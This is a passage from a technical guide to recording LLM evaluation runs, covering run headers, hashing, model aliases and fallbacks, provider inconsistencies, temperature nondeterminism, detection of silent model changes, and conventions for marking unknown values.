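HELM saves every request by default, but its record of the software is weaker. Stanford CRFM's *evaluation run lifecycle* explains that HELM can save specifications but not the code objects that carry them out, so a specification is complete only with the right version of HELM. The tutorial lists no file for package versions, the code commit or the run's status.

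### Typed options and the expanded configuration

A harness can store either the options the user typed or the expanded configuration, with a value for every setting. The typed options are shorter but leave out the defaults, which can differ even within one program. In EleutherAI's harness, one setting controls whether the solved examples appear as a conversation or as a single message. It defaults to a conversation in `simple_evaluate` and to a single message in the lower-level function `evaluate`. EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* gives a third rule for the command line, where turning on the chat template also turns on the conversation format.

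A typed option may also have no effect. The harness ignores generation settings such as temperature on tasks it scores from probabilities, but the general configuration in the results still lists them. Someone who reads "temperature 0.8" there might think the model sampled its answers.

*Evaluation Output*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's evaluation software, contains a sample record with the opposite problem. The record's parameter block lists the temperature and the token limit as `null`, but its command sets them to 0.0 and 4,096. A reader who saw only the parameter block would wrongly conclude that neither setting had been specified.

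It is best to store both the options the evaluator typed, which show what they chose, and the expanded configuration, which shows what the harness used. Inspect stores the arguments a caller passed alongside the full set with defaults, and *JudgeArena* stores the exact command alongside the resolved values.

### Templates, prompts and hashes

The evaluator should save the rendered prompt, which is the full text the model received, with each answer. A prompt template is compact enough for the header, but it doesn't record that full text. EleutherAI's harness, for example, combines the template with a description, separators and solved examples that it may pick at random, and may then apply a chat template. The template is still worth keeping for anyone who wants to apply the same wording to new items.

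Small parts of a prompt template can greatly affect results. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) asked models to draw graphs of reasoning steps and put a sample graph in the prompt to show the output format. Small models copied the sample's shape, and 47.2% of the graphs from Qwen3-8B had disconnected parts. With neutral placeholders in the sample, the rate fell below 2%. The paper prints its templates and SHA-256 hashes of their fixed text.

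SHA-256 is a standard way to compute a 64-character hash of a file. Two files with the same hash are identical for all practical purposes, but different hashes don't show how much the files differ. Even `temperature: 0` and `temperature: 0.0` give different hashes, so a harness should write settings in one fixed format and order before hashing them.

A hash covers only the text that went into it. Liu and colleagues' hashes leave out the question and paragraphs inserted for each item, so they can confirm the wording of the instructions but not the full prompt. A hash also doesn't prove that a run used the file. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) notes that a commit or digest saved in its own records doesn't automatically identify what ran. The harness should therefore hash the loaded data itself, at load time. Anyone who can edit a header can also replace its hash, so a hash protects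 against tampering only if a copy is stored where that person can't access it.

Hashing is also a poor way to hide short texts. If a header contains the hash of a one-letter answer, a reader can hash A, B, C and D and see which one matches.

### Code versions and containers

Evaluators often run code with small edits that they haven't committed, so the commit in the header differs slightly from the code that ran. *JudgeArena* treats the commit plus the name of the launching function as a unique identifier of the executed code, which is true only if nobody had edited the files since the commit. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of an AI product called Praxa, found a test of code that its developers had marked as uncommitted. The test has no commit hash that anyone could use to retrieve that code.

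Saving uncommitted changes as a patch file preserves them, provided the harness also copies any new files that version control isn't tracking yet. A flag only warns the reader that there were changes. Committing everything to a temporary branch before each run is simpler than saving a patch. If the benchmark's code is in a separate repository, the header also needs that repository's commit hash.

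For a container, the header should likewise give the digest alongside the readable tag. The digest fixes the files in the image but not what the container downloads while it runs. It also doesn't identify the machine, which matters when evaluators run the model on their own hardware. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording the graphics processor, its driver and the exact version of the serving software, because another machine can run different low-level code under the same high-level settings. The choice of serving software can also affect answers. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) notes that vLLM, a program for running models quickly, occasionally gives different output from Hugging Face's library.

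### One file or several

Keeping everything in one file prevents people from losing the answers when they copy the header. Separate files make the settings easier to search and publish. In one of Stanford CRFM's public HELM releases, the file of run specifications is 11 MB, while the file that also contains the statistics is 260 MB. Inspect uses a single file but lets people read the header on its own, which provides most of both benefits.

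Aleph Alpha's *Understanding Evaluation Results Guide* describes separate files for metadata, raw outputs and scores, and Batzner and colleagues' shared format also allows a separate file for samples. When the header and answers are in separate files, the header should contain the answer file's name and hash so that a reader can check whether the two belong together.

### A worked run header

The header below is for an invented run on an invented benchmark of arithmetic questions. It is in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. The hashes and the commit are shortened here, but a real header should give them in full.

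```yaml
run_id: 20261118-0902-unitsums-7f3a
status: success
started_at: 2026-11-18T09:02:11Z
ended_at: 2026-11-18T09:47:36Z
model: {sent: heron-2-2026-09-30, returned: heron-2-2026-09-30}
provider: Examplelab API, chat format
benchmark: UnitSums 1.3, 400 items
items_sha256: 5d0c...e917
excluded: {ids: [q088, q214, q371], reason: diagram missing}
harness: evalkit 2.8.1
code_commit: 9c31e07
uncommitted_changes: changes.patch
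command: evalkit run unitsums.yaml --max-tokens 16000
full_config: {file: config.json, sha256: e24f...8a10}
temperature: not_set
reasoning_effort: high
max_output_tokens: 16000
attempts_per_item: 1
scoring: exact number; errors count as wrong
grader_model: not_applicable
counts: {scheduled: 397, answered: 395, errors: 2, retries: 12}
answers: {file: samples.jsonl, sha256: b86d...42c5}
```

| Field | Explanation |
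|---|---|
| `run_id` | Contains the date, the time and four random characters, so no two runs share it |
| `status` | Read "started" until the harness closed the header |
| `started_at` | The harness wrote this before the first request; Z means universal time |
| `ended_at` | Shows that the run took about 45 minutes |
| `model` | The name the evaluator sent and the name in the provider's responses, both snapshots |
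| `provider` | Where the requests went, and in which format |
| `benchmark` | The version and its full size, before exclusions |
| `items_sha256` | The hash of the questions as the harness loaded them |
| `excluded` | Names the three dropped questions, with the reason |
| `harness` | The evaluation software and its release |
| `code_commit` | The last saved version of the evaluator's own code |
| `uncommitted_changes` | The code had unsaved edits, and this file preserves them |
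| `command` | What the evaluator typed |
| `full_config` | Every setting after the harness merged the file, the command and the defaults |
| `temperature` | The evaluator sent no value, so the provider's default applied |
| `reasoning_effort` | The evaluator requested this level |
| `max_output_tokens` | Comes from the command, which replaced the 8,000 in `unitsums.yaml` |
| `attempts_per_item` | The model had one try at each question; retries after failed requests are separate |
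| `scoring` | The rule for a correct answer, and the treatment of errors |
| `grader_model` | A program compared the numbers, so there was no grader model to name |
| `counts` | 397 questions remained after exclusions; two still had no answer after all retries |
| `answers` | The file with prompts, raw responses and marks, which the harness hashed at the end |

`not_set` and `not_applicable` are missing-value codes. If the field were left empty instead, the reader couldn't tell whether the evaluator had skipped the setting, the harness had failed to save it or the setting didn't apply to this run. The commit field in NVIDIA's sample record has this problem because it contains an empty string.

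The counts affect how a reader interprets the score. Suppose the model answered 316 questions correctly. That is 79.6% of the 397 it was supposed to answer, 80.0% of the 395 it answered and 79.0% of the full benchmark. The `scoring` field shows that this run's score is 79.6%.

### Common failures and their signs

An evaluator in a hurry may copy the header from last week's run and edit only the fields that come to mind. The fields they forget keep last week's values, which look normal. Signs of a copied header are two runs with the same ID, answers timestamped before the run started or after it ended, or an answer file that doesn't match its hash. The harness can prevent this by creating every header from scratch.

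If someone overrides a setting on the command line, the archived configuration file won't show the value the run used. In EleutherAI's harness, as in the invented example, the command line takes priority over the file. Comparing the file with the expanded configuration shows which settings changed. If the expanded configuration is missing, a single saved request may be enough to show which value the harness sent.

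A resumed run can mix package versions. When Inspect retries a failed run, it creates a new log and tries to reuse the samples that already finished. If the evaluator has upgraded a package in the meantime, some answers come from the old version, although the new header may list only the current one. A sample start time earlier than the log's own suggests that the sample was reused.

Response caches carry a similar risk. *Emergi-PersonaOS* reuses a stored answer only if the model name, inputs, prompts and generation settings all match. But if the name is an alias, it can still match after the provider has moved the alias to a new model, so the cache can return the old model's answer. A header for a resumed run should list each attempt and its versions separately, much as the provenance file in ZeroProofML's *Benchmark Artifact Glossary* keeps a history of resume attempts.

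Overwritten logs are hard to notice because the evidence is gone. The usual sign is that there are fewer logs than runs in the shell history or on the provider's bill. HELM names a run's folder after the benchmark and model, with no timestamp, so two runs with the same options and suite name share a folder. The layout in Aleph Alpha's guide has the same problem because its folder names contain a hash of the configuration, which stays the same when someone repeats a run. Inspect and Hugging Face's Lighteval put a timestamp in the file name, as Hugging Face's *Saving and reading results* shows for Lighteval, and *Actions with Receipts* (2026) gives each seed its own folder. A harness should also never write to a file that already exists.

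Detailed logs can expose secrets. A harness that saves the exact command also saves any password or API key typed into it, so keys belong in environment variables, and the header should give only the variable's name. UK AISI's *inspect log* warns that error reports can also leak API keys if an option to include the values of local variables is turned on. Searching the logs before publication for the fixed prefixes that many providers put on their keys will catch most leaks. If a key becomes public, the evaluator has to cancel it, because deleting the log doesn't remove other people's copies.

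Private test questions can leak the same way, since the rendered prompts contain them in full. EleutherAI's harness has options to upload samples to Hugging Face and make them public. This is useful for an open benchmark but could ruin a private one if later models train on the questions. The evaluator can publish the header and keep the answer file private. If every private question includes a unique marker string, the evaluator can also search public files for copies.

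## Establishing which model answered and with what settings

An evaluator's configuration file records only the model and settings they requested. Before the model answers, the provider may resolve an alias to a particular version, a router may choose between several hosts, and the server may ignore, cap or replace a parameter. The header therefore needs separate fields for the requested model, the model named in the response, the requested settings, and any evidence of the settings actually used.

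In this invented example, three of the requested values did not fully take effect:

```yaml
model_requested: heron-2
models_returned: {heron-2-2026-09-30: 391, heron-1-2026-03-11: 6}
settings_requested: {temperature: 0, reasoning_effort: high, max_output_tokens: 16000}
settings_evidence:
  temperature: server rejected it; harness resent requests without it
  reasoning_effort: median 5,900 reasoning tokens; 1,100 in a trial at low
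  max_output_tokens: 11 answers stopped at exactly 8,192 tokens
```

The alias pointed to the September snapshot for most questions, but an older model answered six. The temperature setting never took effect. The reasoning effort setting probably did, since the model used far more tokens than in a short trial at low effort. The server seems to have capped answers at about half the requested length. Because this cap is inferred from 11 answers, the evaluator should record it as evidence and leave the requested limit of 16,000 unchanged.

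### Aliases, snapshots and fallback models

The form of a model name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its names with the 4.6 generation. A reviewer who insists on a date would wrongly reject `claude-sonnet-4-6`, so it helps to note in the header whether the name is an alias or a snapshot.

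The date of a run is useful even when the model name specifies an exact snapshot. Anthropic keeps the weights and configuration behind a model ID constant, but it can change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model, and these changes occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

Another model can also answer on purpose. Several recent Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and an evaluator can ask the API to retry declined requests on a different model. A cybersecurity score for Claude Fable 5 could then include answers from Claude Opus 4.8. As Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains, the response's `model` field names the model that answered, and `usage.iterations` lists every attempt. Two details can mislead a harness:

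- If the answer arrives as a stream and the classifier declines partway through, the first event has already named the requested model. The harness has to read the later events to find the one that finished the answer.
- After one fallback, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. In a long agent task, a single declined request could hand over most of the work.

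According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records the requested model and the model that served each generation, and totals the fallbacks for each sample. Without a fallback to another model, a refused sample typically scores zero, the same as a failure to solve the task. Running an evaluation with or without fallbacks can be reasonable, but the two policies measure different things, so the header should give the policy and the number of refusals.

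Anthropic also retires snapshots, after which requests to them fail. In *Model deprecations*, it promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year from the date in its name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench Hard score differed by more than 35 points between two scaffolds. The model retires on 22 January 2027, and the comparison can't be rerun through Anthropic's API after that.

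Other hosts set their own schedules, and the notice can be much shorter. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts models from several developers, gives 14 days' notice. An evaluator who expects to repeat a run should check the model's retirement date before the first run.

### Differences between providers

In its provider comparison, Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the provider to isolate its effect, and averaged each score over four runs. It retried failed requests up to three times and counted any that still failed as wrong answers. It also ran one of the models, GLM-4.6, as both the agent and the customer in the retail part of tau-bench.

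Providers served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. But part of the spread in GLM-4.6's scores came from six hosts rejecting requests that exceeded rate limits, especially requests sent through OpenRouter. These rejections substantially lowered the scores for reasons unrelated to answer quality. An evaluator who waited and retried could have gotten a higher score from the same host.

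Small gaps in such a comparison may also be due to chance. Even averaging four runs leaves a standard error of up to 1.5 points per provider, so a difference of two or three points isn't strong evidence that two providers really differ.

The settings failures are more useful for record-keeping because they leave traces. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut answers off below their advertised token limits, even when the request set a higher one. A log of output lengths would show many answers ending at the same point. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss, which would show up as similar token counts at all three effort levels. Running a handful of questions at the lowest and highest levels before the main run is an easy way to catch this.

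Routers can also change their behaviour from one day to the next. OpenRouter ignored its `reasoning.effort` parameter on Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, when it began passing the value to Anthropic. Two runs with identical configuration files, one on 20 June and one on 24 June, could have used different effort levels. The header should name the router and the host it routed to, and an evaluator who wants a clean comparison should fix the host in advance.

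A reseller may serve a different model altogether. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how long a sequence of identical letters a model can count before it usually gets the total wrong. The limit and the particular wrong answers vary so much between models that together they work as a fingerprint. Dai and Fan sent 210 such questions under each of several model names that one reseller advertised:

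| Names tested | Limit the reseller's models showed | Limits Dai and Fan had measured for the real models |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Claude names | 460 to 480 for all eight | 92 to 622 |
| Three GPT and two Grok names | 44 to 46 for all five | 94 to 226 |

The operator later confirmed that one Opus-class model, running inside a coding scaffold, answered requests for all the Claude names, and that one small OpenAI model answered requests for the others. A returned model name is therefore only as reliable as the server that sends it. For an important result, the developer's own API is safer, or at least a useful reference for checking another host.

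Dai and Fan also found a provider whose errors looked like successful responses. For two models, any system message that asked for a bare integer triggered a server error, but the provider returned a success status code with the error message in the body. A harness that checked only the status code would have recorded an empty answer. Saving the whole response body prevents this and preserves stop reasons, token counts and any fingerprint of the serving system. The sample responses in Anthropic's documentation include a message ID, a model name and token counts, but no fingerprint.

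### Models that reject or ignore settings

An evaluator can no longer assume that a model's temperature is adjustable. Of the 205 models that Dai and Fan tested, 33 offered no control over temperature, including many of the frontier models, and another 25 did not accept a seed. The effect of sending a temperature anyway depends on the model and the route, and some models reject only certain values. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), for example, had to omit the parameter for Kimi K2.6, which rejects a temperature of 0.

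| Model and route | Response to a temperature setting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family (27 models) | Error | Dai and Fan |
| Claude 4.7 and later, older API versions | Error unless the value is the default | Anthropic |
| Any Claude model, API version 2026-10-21 | Error | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter | Request succeeds; the value has no effect | OpenRouter |
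| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Request succeeds; the value has no effect | Dai and Fan |
| Kimi K2.6 | Error at temperature 0 | *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) |

An error alerts the evaluator at once. A silently ignored setting is worse because the log shows a successful request at temperature 0. Which of these happens can depend on the request's route. Dai and Fan list Claude Opus 5 as ignoring the temperature, but according to Anthropic's migration guide, any non-default value returns an error. A router that drops the parameter could explain the difference. The header should include the API version, because under the newest version even an older Claude model that used to accept a temperature now rejects it.

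The harness in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), a study of long-context benchmarks, requests temperature 0 on every call, retries without the parameter if the server returns an error, and records what it actually sent. The records show that all 3,600 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 used temperature 0, while all 2,366 calls to Claude Opus 4.7 used the provider's default, so readers can see that the two models ran under different conditions. This method doesn't catch a server that accepts the parameter and ignores it. To check for this, the evaluator can send one open-ended prompt, such as a request for a short story, 20 times at temperature 0. If all 20 stories have different plots, the setting probably had no effect.

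Reasoning settings need similar care because the same request can have different effects on different models. According to Anthropic, a request with no thinking setting runs without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5. On both models, the output cap covers the reasoning and the visible answer together, so a cap that left enough room on Opus 4.8 may cut off answers on Opus 5. Anthropic also changed how many tokens each effort level allocates between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so "high" is not the same amount of work on both. Through OpenRouter, a request for the "xhigh" level on a Claude model older than Opus 4.7 runs at "high" instead.

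For models like these, the evaluator should record the exact parameter name and value in the request, how the server responded, and the tokens used. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports such settings well. For GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, it gives the model identifiers, the query dates, the effort level with each provider's name for the parameter, and the 24,000-token budget and which tokens count toward it. It also explains that Opus 5 rejects sampling parameters, so it ran at the provider's defaults.

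Anthropic's Models API returns each model's token limits and capabilities, and saving that response at the start of the run takes one extra request. These are the advertised limits, but Epoch AI's results show that a host may apply lower ones.

### Graders without a temperature setting

Evaluators tend to choose the tested model's settings with some care but forget the grader's. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its grader without setting a temperature or seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on items near the pass mark disagreed up to about 50% of the time, which is about what random pass/fail verdicts would produce.

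Setting the temperature to 0 made the grader's verdicts vary less between runs but did not make them fully consistent. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. One or two of the seven borderline items still changed verdict, even when the grader could choose only the most probable token.

Seven borderline items can't show how much a whole benchmark score would move. In a hypothetical suite of 500 items, seven that each passed half the time would give the score a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. The problem is more serious when a single verdict decides something, such as whether a model passes a safety requirement.

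Other evidence suggests that a grader's temperature matters more for single verdicts than for averages. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a grader score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1. But the correlation between the mean of the five scores and the intended order was about 0.88 at every temperature. An evaluator who can't lower the grader's temperature can therefore recover much of the stability by averaging several verdicts.

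*Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) graded 23 students' notebooks five times with each of four OpenAI models. With GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, 65.2% of students received the same total every time. With GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, 13.0% did. The two models differ in more than temperature, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) provides a cleaner test of temperature on a different task, refusing harmful requests consistently. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

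Changing the grader can also unintentionally change the temperature. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* graded 16 models with Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 and four others with Claude Opus 4.8, which doesn't accept a temperature of 0. The prompt and decision rules were identical. When independent graders regraded 100 answers for the study, raw agreement was 89% to 94%. This is reassuring for large differences between models, but the remaining disagreement is enough to affect close comparisons.

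### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Answers can vary at temperature 0 because the token probabilities themselves can change slightly between requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the cause to how servers group requests:

1. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition affects the total. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each step rounds 100.4 down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.
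2. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. To keep the hardware busy, its low-level routines may divide up long sums differently for different batch sizes.
3. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which the evaluator can't see or control.
4. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost tied, the other one may come out ahead.
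5. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so one changed token can alter the rest of the answer.

A fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same output, because it fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. Suppose the draw is 0.5000 and the sampler picks the first of two words whenever the draw is below that word's probability. If that probability falls from 0.5001 to 0.4999, the same draw produces the second word.

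Thinking Machines Lab shows that the same server gives the same results if it receives exactly the same batch. The common explanation for varying results, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, is therefore mostly wrong for language models. This means people who host their own models can fix the problem.

To demonstrate it, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. It received 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, this fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from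 26 to 42 seconds. That slowdown is acceptable for many evaluations, but customers of a commercial API can't switch the fix on themselves.

Hardware also affects results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9% with the number and type of graphics processors and the batch size, even though the model always chose the most probable token. Reasoning models are especially sensitive to these differences because a small early change can alter the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

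Differently worded answers can get the same score, since the 80 answers about Feynman could all be correct. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary between runs. They ran five hosted models on eight tasks ten times each, with settings that should have made the output repeatable. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave consistent results on every task. They propose reporting two agreement rates, one for the raw text and one for the answers extracted from it. The second is usually more informative for an evaluation.

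Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, try to express the leftover variation as a single number. For a serving environment *I*, which includes the hardware, load and batch size, they define an equivalent temperature *T*ₙ(*I*). This is the temperature at which an ideal, perfectly repeatable system would vary as much as the real one does at a nominal temperature of 0. The background temperature is its average over the environments a request might meet:

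*T*_bg = E[*T*ₙ(*I*)]

Researchers estimated the effective temperature of GPT-4.1 nano when its temperature is set to 0. They asked the model 200 questions 100 times each at that setting and limited the answers to 32 tokens. They then ran two small local models at many temperatures to find which temperature gave the most similar pattern of repeated answers. The best match was 0.05 with one local model and 0.10 with the other, an average of 0.075. Using only 30 questions, they estimated 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.

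These estimates are too rough to put in a run header as a property of the model. The estimate for GPT-4.1 nano doubled with a different reference model. Short answers can also hide divergence. The Feynman answers did not diverge until the 103rd token, so with a 32-token limit they would all have matched and given an estimate of 0. Claude Sonnet 4's estimate of 0 may reflect the same limitation.

It is unclear how much an evaluator loses when a model has no temperature setting. Dai and Fan repeated their counting test five times on nine such models and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0. The standard deviation of the measured limit ranged from 0.7% to 6% for the nine and was 7.2% for Sonnet, the least stable of the ten. One control model isn't enough to conclude that temperature is irrelevant, and the grading studies suggest that it matters. But the result shows that repeated runs are still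 needed at temperature 0.

Many papers still treat temperature 0 as a guarantee of deterministic output. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of how agents use tools, describes its Claude runs as deterministic because they used temperature 0. A more accurate entry would be "temperature 0 requested, one run". If there were several runs, the header should also give their dates, since repeats on a single day can be misleading. In early trials for *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), nine of ten runs of one case on the same day at temperature 0 agreed, but all three runs six days later gave the opposite answer.

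### Testing for silent changes

A shift like that could come from a change in load or in the model, and providers don't always announce model changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, so published weights don't guarantee a stable service. The providers did not confirm the individual changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

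The method compares the log-probabilities of a single token over time. It would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives the study tested. It works only if the provider exposes log-probabilities. Otherwise, an evaluator can send a small fixed set of prompts before and after the main run and compare the answers. If the run lasts several days, it is worth sending them in the middle too, because a change can happen mid-run. *You've Changed* (2025), which detects changes from features of the generated text, warns that this could have happened during its own data collection.

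The number of prompts depends on how often answers differ when nothing has changed. Suppose, as an invented example, that several sessions on different days show that 5% of the extracted answers normally differ from a reference set. The evaluator wants a false alarm rate below 5%, so the threshold for suspecting a change rises with the number of prompts:

| Prompts | Suspect a change at | False alarms | Chance of detection if 10% now differ | If 15% now differ |
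|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 differences | 3.8% | 38% | 78% |
| 100 | 10 differences | 2.8% | 55% | 94% |
| 200 | 16 differences | 4.4% | 86% | over 99% |

These figures assume that the prompts are independent and that the 5% rate is accurate. Fifty prompts are enough to detect a replaced model, which would probably change many answers, but not a subtle update. About 200 short prompts, close to the 210 questions in Dai and Fan's reseller check, is sensible for most evaluations and costs little compared with an agent benchmark.

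The test prompts should have short answers that a program can compare. Some should be difficult enough that the model gets them wrong, because two quite different models will both answer easy questions correctly. If the model has no temperature setting and its answers vary a lot, the evaluator can send each prompt several times and compare how often each answer appears. The test prompts must use the same provider, request format and settings as the main run, and the evaluator should log the answers with timestamps.

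If the number of differences exceeds the threshold, something in the model or its serving system has probably changed, but the test can't identify what. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantization, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate the original), further reinforcement learning and a new system prompt as possible causes. The test also doesn't show whether the benchmark score changed, or in which direction. To find out, the evaluator has to rerun part of the benchmark and compare the new answers with the original ones.

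If the answers stay the same, a large change that affects this kind of prompt is unlikely. A smaller one could still have occurred, and short questions may not reveal a change that affects only long agent tasks. The test also can't detect a substitution made before the first session, because both sets of answers would come from the same wrong model.

For an open-weight model, the evaluator can check whether the provider is serving the model it claims to by comparing the provider's answers with those from a local copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) develops a statistical test for this and considers providers that try to avoid detection. Such a provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise the test prompts and route them to the real one. The test prompts should therefore look like ordinary traffic, and the evaluator should mix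 them in with the benchmark questions rather than send them all at once.

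## Marking a setting as unknown

Even careful evaluators end up with some empty fields, and an empty field is ambiguous. If a header contains `temperature:` with nothing after it, at least six different things could have happened:

| What happened | What a later reader may infer |
|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the temperature | The model ran at some temperature, possibly any value the provider accepts. There is no record to look for, so only indirect evidence can help |
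| Someone recorded it, but the record is gone | A backup or a colleague's copy may still have the value |
| The evaluator sent no temperature, so an undisclosed default applied | The request is fully known. Runs of the same model through the same provider at about the same time probably shared a temperature, whatever it was |
| The setting doesn't apply to this model or task | There is no value to find, and the record is not incomplete |
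| The evaluator knows the value but withholds it | Someone could answer the question, but the refusal is no clue to the value |
| Nobody has looked it up yet | Nothing about the run. The value may be in a log in the same folder |

These differences affect what an analyst can conclude. Suppose someone tests two prompts on the same model on the same afternoon, and one scores 4 points higher. If both runs left the temperature unset, the provider almost certainly applied the same default to both, so temperature is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If nobody recorded either temperature, one run could have used 0 and the other 1.

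"Not applicable" is easy to overuse. It fits temperature when a harness scores a task directly from token probabilities. But a model that rejects the temperature parameter still selects tokens by some method, so only the requested temperature is not applicable, and the effective temperature is unknown.

Blanks also distort statistics about record-keeping. Suppose 100 of the 250 runs in an archive have no recorded temperature, which looks like a completeness rate of 60%. If the harness scored 40 of them from probabilities, and the evaluators deliberately sent no temperature for another 30, then only the remaining 30 records fail to show what the evaluator did.

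### Omitted and unknown fields in Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever records unknown parameters as missing instead of filling in defaults. Batzner and colleagues kept the list of required fields short so that they could include existing results that a stricter standard would exclude. A record must identify the run, its source, the harness, the model and the scores, but the date of the run and all the generation settings are optional.

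This policy has brought in about 230,000 results, but few include basic details of the run. In the data from May 2026, the inference platform is "unreported" for 184,929 runs (80.56%) and "unknown" for another 42,260 (18.41%). Only about 1% of runs have a named platform.

That share is so low partly because 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight, the platform was present in 27% of rows on average and the temperature in 23%, so the two settings are about equally rare by this measure. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* makes platforms look far more neglected because it compares a platform figure that weights every row equally (2%) with a temperature figure that weights every format equally (less than 25%).

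Batzner and colleagues describe the rows without a platform as either omitting the field or explicitly marking it as unknown, which is presumably the difference between the two labels. In principle, this difference helps readers decide whether to check the original paper or log. Checking may be worthwhile when the field is omitted, because it's unclear whether anyone has looked. It is less likely to succeed when the field is marked "unknown", which suggests that someone looked and found nothing.

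The meaning of "unknown" depends in practice on who or what wrote it. People probably didn't investigate 42,260 runs one by one. If an import program writes "unknown" whenever its source has no platform column, the label carries no more information than an omission. Unless a record also shows who entered "unknown" and what they checked, the safest reading of both labels is that nobody may have looked.

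### How other fields mark missing values

Astronomers store images in FITS files, whose headers consist of 80-character lines with a keyword, an equals sign and usually a value. The format distinguishes a text value of zero length, a text value that contains only a space, and an undefined value, where only spaces follow the equals sign. An undefined value also has no data type, unless the standard fixes one for that keyword.

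This rule stops a missing number from turning into text. The mailing list thread *How to read and write keyword with no value with astropy.io.fits?* describes this problem in Astropy, a Python library that reads and writes these files. One contributor argued that an empty string marks the field as text, so a tool that expects a number would reject it. They also expected a fix to break existing code that treated empty and undefined as equivalent. It is much easier to separate the two when designing a format than to do so later.

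DICOM, the standard for medical images, separates the question of whether a field is present from whether it has a value. Under DICOM's *Data Structures and Encoding* (2026), a "Type 2" field must be in the file but can be empty if the value is unknown. Leaving the field out is an error. The receiving system can therefore tell a missing value from a device that doesn't support the field. Other types are stricter or looser:

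- A Type 1 field DICOM requires to have a value.
- A Type 3 field is optional, and DICOM gives an empty one the same meaning as an absent one.
- A Type 2C field follows the Type 2 rule only under a stated condition. DICOM gives the example of inversion time, which some image types require only if the scan used an inversion recovery sequence. An evaluation header could treat the grader's temperature the same way and require it only when a model does the grading.

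An empty Type 2 field looks the same whether the operator didn't know the value or had a reason not to give it.

FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records from the standards body HL7, also records why a value is missing. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* defines 15 codes, including `not-applicable`, `masked` for information hidden for privacy or security, and `error` for a system failure. The general code `unknown` has four narrower codes under it, for when the source didn't know, the source declined to answer, nobody asked, or the value may become known later. According to HL7 Europe's *Handling Missing Data*, a sender omits an optional element that has no data, but must give a reason if the element is required. A hospital can therefore register a patient without inventing a date of birth. In FHIR's JSON files, the code goes in a separate property called `_birthDate`, so the date field contains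 only dates.

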